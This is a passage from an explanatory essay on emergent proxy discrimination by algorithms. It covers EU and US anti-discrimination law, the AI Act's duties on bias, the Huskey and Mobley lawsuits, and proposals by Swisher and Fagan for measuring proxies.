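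In the pool of 400 loan applicants, if a bank refuses northern drivers and southern cooks, everyone it refuses belongs to the ethnic minority, so the correspondence is exact. If northern firms hired only minority drivers, a northern driver might have had a different job or address but for ethnicity. If the pattern were an accident of who applied, ethnicity would have made no difference to either. A combination can therefore be a perfect statistical proxy for ethnicity without being inextricably linked to it.

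Most real combinations of features would not correspond exactly to a protected group. The lender's three features and the changing postcode both apply to some people outside the group, so a claimant in either case would probably have to argue indirect discrimination.

That claim requires no proof of intent either. Once the claimant has shown the disadvantage, the company must show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Avoiding bad loans is presumably legitimate, so the dispute would be over whether a less harmful model could avoid them nearly as well. The claimant may not have to identify the proxy. In *Danfoss* (1989), a case about an opaque pay system, the European Court held that once a worker shows that women earn less than men on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate.

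Indirect discrimination law also covers proxies that form late. Once a change in the population had turned the postcode in the lender's rule into a proxy, the lender would have to justify refusing people who live there, even though the rule had not changed.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply before anybody sues. Most of them concern "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, and life and health insurance. Developers must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

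A developer usually needs data on people's ethnicity to look for an ethnic proxy, but European data-protection law generally prohibits processing such data. Article 10(5) of the Act makes an exception where the data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must restrict access to the data, may not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The exception covers ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Developers do not need it to test for proxies for sex or age, which are not special categories of data.

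The duty to delete the data protects privacy but makes proxies that appear late harder to detect. A developer who corrects a model at launch and then deletes the data will have to collect them again to find out whether a postcode has since become a proxy.

Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, as in the feedback loops described earlier. This rule does not cover a fixed model in a changing population, although the Act separately requires developers to monitor high-risk systems in use. A system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that the developer specified in advance and the original assessment covered, because the Act does not treat them as substantial modifications. Nobody can specify an emergent proxy in advance,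 so it may be unclear whether a newly formed one counts as a substantial modification.

These provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, the duty to control feedback loops does not yet bind anyone in December 2026. The European Commission's proposal for these amendments also moved the exception for sensitive data into a separate article, which would cover systems that are not high-risk and could apply before the high-risk rules.

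### Why intent matters in the United States

In American law, plaintiffs who allege disparate treatment generally have to prove a discriminatory purpose unless the policy explicitly classifies people by race or sex. Under *Feeney*, it is not enough that the decision-maker knew how the policy would affect a group. Swisher considers this doctrine "essentially useless" against algorithms because a statistical procedure has no purposes, though the people who build or use it may.

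A court can sometimes infer purpose from the proxy itself. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives the example of a university that routinely rejects applicants with foreign accents. The link between accent and national origin is so obvious that the university probably knows about it, and the inference is stronger if someone points out the link and the university keeps rejecting these applicants. This reasoning works poorly for emergent proxies, which are usually inconspicuous. It might apply to a company that kept a proxy after an audit revealed it, although under *Feeney* the company could reply that it kept the proxy for its accuracy.

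A disparate impact claim requires no proof of intent. In employment, the plaintiff first shows that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying an equally effective alternative that disadvantages the group less and that the employer refuses to adopt.

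Swisher argues that algorithms make the first step harder for plaintiffs. If a disparity results from a hundred interacting features, the plaintiff can't say which one is responsible. The problem is real but may be smaller than Swisher suggests, at least in employment. The Civil Rights Act allows a plaintiff to challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis, and a model that combines a hundred features seems likely to qualify.

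### What federal agencies stopped doing

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints against employers, told its staff to close pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began to remove disparate impact from its lending rules. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Swisher notes that in January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to abolish its disparate-impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts.

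An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so people can still sue over disparate impact in employment and housing. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it applies to housing. People already could not sue under the rules that the Justice Department repealed, because the Court had decided in 2001 that only the government could enforce them.

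The change matters particularly for emergent proxies because a single rejected applicant rarely has enough information to detect one. An agency can demand records about thousands of applicants before anyone knows what is wrong, but a private plaintiff has to allege a plausible disparity first and then litigate to get the company's data, which has taken years in both of the leading cases.

### Huskey v. State Farm

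Jacqueline Huskey sued the insurer State Farm in December 2022. She and a second plaintiff, Riian Wynn, allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) that the way State Farm processes homeowners' claims has discriminatory effects. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, they believe that fraud-detection software was biased against Black homeowners, who had to go through more steps than white homeowners to get their claims paid.

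In September 2023 the court dismissed parts of the case but let the main disparate-impact claim proceed, because the plaintiffs had statistical evidence and had connected it to the software. Five months later, a judge noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether any such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". The judge told the parties to identify the tools before examining how they worked, and left the data on claims for a later phase. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and denied the plaintiffs' request to make it hand over more evidence.

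The parties were still exchanging evidence in February 2026, and the court has not decided whether the case can proceed as a class action. More than three years after Huskey sued, the public record contains no test of whether State Farm's software uses a proxy for race.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, whose hundred-odd rejections came up earlier, is Black, over 40 and disabled. He argues that Workday's software, which employers use to compare or rank applicants, filters out people like him. In 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims to continue.

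A Workday spokesperson told ITPro, in *'The claims in the suit are false'*, that the company's technology looks only at job qualifications, not at traits such as race, age or disability, and that customers make the hiring decisions. The first point would rebut a claim that the software uses race or age directly, but not a claim that it uses proxies for them.

One allegation in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* describes a proxy that would form after deployment. According to the court's May 2025 order, the plaintiffs say that a tool called Workday Assessment Connector can detect that an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. If the tool has no data on group membership, it could do this only through other features. The proxies might then differ from one employer to another.

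In the same order, the court nevertheless provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join a collective claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the bar for this step as low. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Workday had objected that a tool might train itself on each employer's different workforce. The court rejected the objection because the plaintiffs had alleged a single policy of using Workday's system to screen applicants.

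Workday lost two more rulings in the summer of 2026. In June the judge let the claims under California law proceed because the company has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. In July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

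In May 2026, however, the court refused to give Mobley Workday's bias-testing data. According to Swisher, the court accepted Workday's statement that its lawyers had selected the data and that the testing served as legal advice, though the underlying data might still be available. Law firms now recommend that companies run bias tests through their lawyers, which lets a company learn that its model contains a proxy when the people it rejects cannot.

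Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the latest filings, from 10 November. Workday wants the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It also opposes proposed class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of applicants. It argues that two companies built the three challenged features, trained them on different data and left each customer to switch them on. The Assessment Connector is not one of the three. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

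Two of Workday's arguments concern whether anyone can prove that the software uses proxies. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday handed over contain no ages. Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or no response, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This makes it harder to infer that the software caused any particular rejection. But the comparison covers people who joined the lawsuit and does not compare older with younger applicants, so it cannot show whether the software favoured either group.

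### An information ceiling

Much in these cases depends on evidence that the plaintiffs do not have. In *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (2026), Swisher proposes shifting the inquiry from individual features to the information in a model's output.

The first of Swisher's three reforms would presume discrimination if the mutual information between the output and a protected attribute exceeded a legal ceiling. For race X and output Y, the measure is

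I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum covers every combination of race and output. With two groups and two possible outputs, it runs from 0 bits, if the output reveals nothing about race, to at most 1. Swisher imagines a tool that recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The result is 0.278 bits, well above a suggested ceiling of 0.1. A court could reach this conclusion without knowing which features were responsible, so the test would work for combinations that have no name.

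The suggested ceiling is surprisingly lenient, though. These are the results for three tools, with 500 applicants in each group:

| White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio of rates | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.278 bits |
| 300 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.016 bits |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 bits |

The second and third tools would both fail the American regulators' 0.8 threshold but would be far below Swisher's ceiling. The third recommends no Black applicants at all, but it is below the ceiling because it recommends so few people that its output reveals little about the race of a typical applicant. Swisher expects lawmakers to adjust the ceiling as they gain experience and to vary it by field. But any ceiling low enough to catch the third tool would also catch many tools with modest disparities, unless it took account of how many people each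 tool selects. Testing the underlying scores instead of the final recommendations might help, since scores can differ between groups even when almost everyone is rejected.

The test also does not show that an output is a proxy in Prince and Schwarcz's sense, since an accurate model could exceed the ceiling by using income alone. Swisher regards a classification with bad consequences as functionally discriminatory whether or not the output is such a proxy. The test is therefore more a new measure of disparate impact than a way to tell proxies from other correlated variables.

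Swisher says companies could usually calculate mutual information from their existing data. But the calculation requires data on the protected attribute, and in *Mobley* the data do not include age.

### Assessment and design

Swisher's second reform would require organisations to complete a "classification impact assessment" before using a model for important decisions. They would have to report what categories the model creates, how much those categories reveal about protected attributes, and their likely consequences. A public agency or independent auditor would examine the training data, features and test results, and affected communities could comment. Because the duty would not depend on a lawsuit, companies could not avoid it by sending their tests to a lawyer.

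The assessment would also cover feedback loops. Swisher argues that a label such as "high-risk" is partly self-fulfilling, since a defendant detained because of it may lose their job and become more likely to offend. The assessment could anticipate some proxies that form this way, but the organisation would still have to repeat it after launch.

The third reform would make fairness the default in design. Developers would have to keep every model below the information ceiling unless they could show a compelling reason to exceed it and prove that no less discriminatory design would work. This would move the burden from rejected applicants to the companies that hold the data. Swisher recognises that a hostile court might treat the ceiling as a racial classification after *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), where the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. Swisher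 answers that the ceiling limits the design of a system and gives no individual an advantage because of race.

### Comparing models by their proxy power

Fagan proposes that if two models achieve a lawful goal equally well, the company should use the one with less total "proxy power", which is roughly how strongly a model's variables stand in for protected attributes. This fits existing law, since plaintiffs can already win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

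In Fagan's example, a bank predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. The omitted-variable test shows that both are proxies for marital status. Fagan then supposes that an applicant's military service predicts default equally well and is unrelated to marital status. In that case, the bank should switch to military service. Fagan admits that such a replacement is unlikely, since any variable that matches marital status in predicting default is probably correlated with it.

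Removing a proxy therefore usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The lender's three-feature model achieves 66% of the improvement that knowing A would bring, and dropping one feature reduces this to 53%. Fagan's basic rule would not require the lender to drop that feature. For cases like this, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on proxy power over time. They would then face much the same choice of threshold as under Swisher's ceiling.

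Fagan describes measuring total proxy power by testing the correlation between each variable and the protected class. This would miss an emergent proxy such as the combination of postcode and occupation in the pool of 400. Fagan also discusses variables made by combining others, but an analyst would first have to find the right combination.

Fagan would leave plaintiffs to find better models, provided they can get the testing data, while Swisher would make companies justify the models they use. After the ruling on Workday's tests, that data looks difficult for plaintiffs to get.

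### A political choice

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that no formal property separates proxies for race from the many other variables that correlate with it, so better measurement cannot settle what counts as a proxy. In the article's view, somebody has to decide, and should justify that decision by what equality requires.

American judges have been inconsistent about what counts as a proxy for race. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let only descendants of people living in Hawaii in 1778 vote for the trustees of an agency serving Indigenous Hawaiians. The Court called ancestry a proxy for race, although some white residents had the required ancestry and some Polynesian residents did not. Yet courts have declined to treat certain hairstyles strongly associated with Black Americans as racial proxies. In *Students for Fair Admissions*, Justice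 Clarence Thomas argued that "freedmen", a term for formerly enslaved people in laws passed after the Civil War, was not a racial category because not all Black Americans had been enslaved.

Programmers now make similar choices with less scrutiny. A developer may delete postcodes from a model but keep other variables that correlate just as strongly with race, without explaining why. Statistical methods that remove the racial part of every input do not avoid the problem, according to the article, because they assume that race can be separated from its proxies. Officials have historically used ancestry, birthplace and language to decide what race a person was.

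Measurement is still useful under this argument, because a company needs to know that its model refuses 30% of one group and 5% of another before anyone can debate whether that is acceptable. Swisher's proposal is not really the opposite of the argument either, since Swisher accepts that any ceiling would be a somewhat arbitrary policy choice. The article's criticism applies more strongly to companies that make such choices privately and present them as technical.

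### Groups the law does not recognise

All these proposals check a model's results against a list of protected attributes. Mann and Matzner (2019) identified a problem that such a check cannot find, which they called emergent discrimination. An algorithm can build a profile from data about some people and apply it to others in a different place, and the profile may disadvantage a group that matches no attribute on the list.

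Some of these groups combine protected attributes. Suppose a model refuses all older women and all younger men, and accepts everyone else. If the four groups are equal in size, it refuses half of each sex and half of each age group, so a test of sex or age alone would show no disparity. EU law may not help the older women, because in *Parris* (2016) the Court of Justice declined to recognise discrimination based on two grounds together where neither ground alone was enough to establish it.

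Other groups have no connection with any protected attribute. An insurer's model might set higher premiums for people who fill in forms without capital letters, charge their phones at midday and have moved house twice in five years. These people would have no claim under American civil-rights statutes, which protect only the attributes they list. The EU's employment directive also has a fixed list. In *Kaltoft* (2014), the European Court of Justice refused to add obesity to it, though it accepted that obesity might sometimes amount to a disability.

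One may object that this sorting is not discrimination. Any model that gives different people different prices disadvantages somebody, and if every resulting group had a claim, the law would prohibit prediction. Many philosophers reserve the word "discrimination" for the treatment of socially salient groups, in which membership affects how people are treated in many parts of life. Being Black can affect a person's dealings with landlords, employers and the police, whereas typing without capital letters affects almost nothing outside the insurer's model. The insurer's customers may have good reason to complain of an arbitrary price, but the remedy could come from consumer law or insurance regulation.

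The objection is weaker if many companies use the same model. People whom one lender refuses for an obscure reason can go to another, but if every lender buys the same score, they will all refuse the same people. Those people's profile would then affect their lives much as a salient characteristic does, even if none of them knew what they had in common. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* goes further and argues that companies could create new racialised groups in this way. It criticises the US government's settlement with Meta for adopting a narrow idea of a racial proxy, which left the company free to keep constructing groups for housing, job and credit advertisements. The article concedes that the consequences of such grouping are still unknown.
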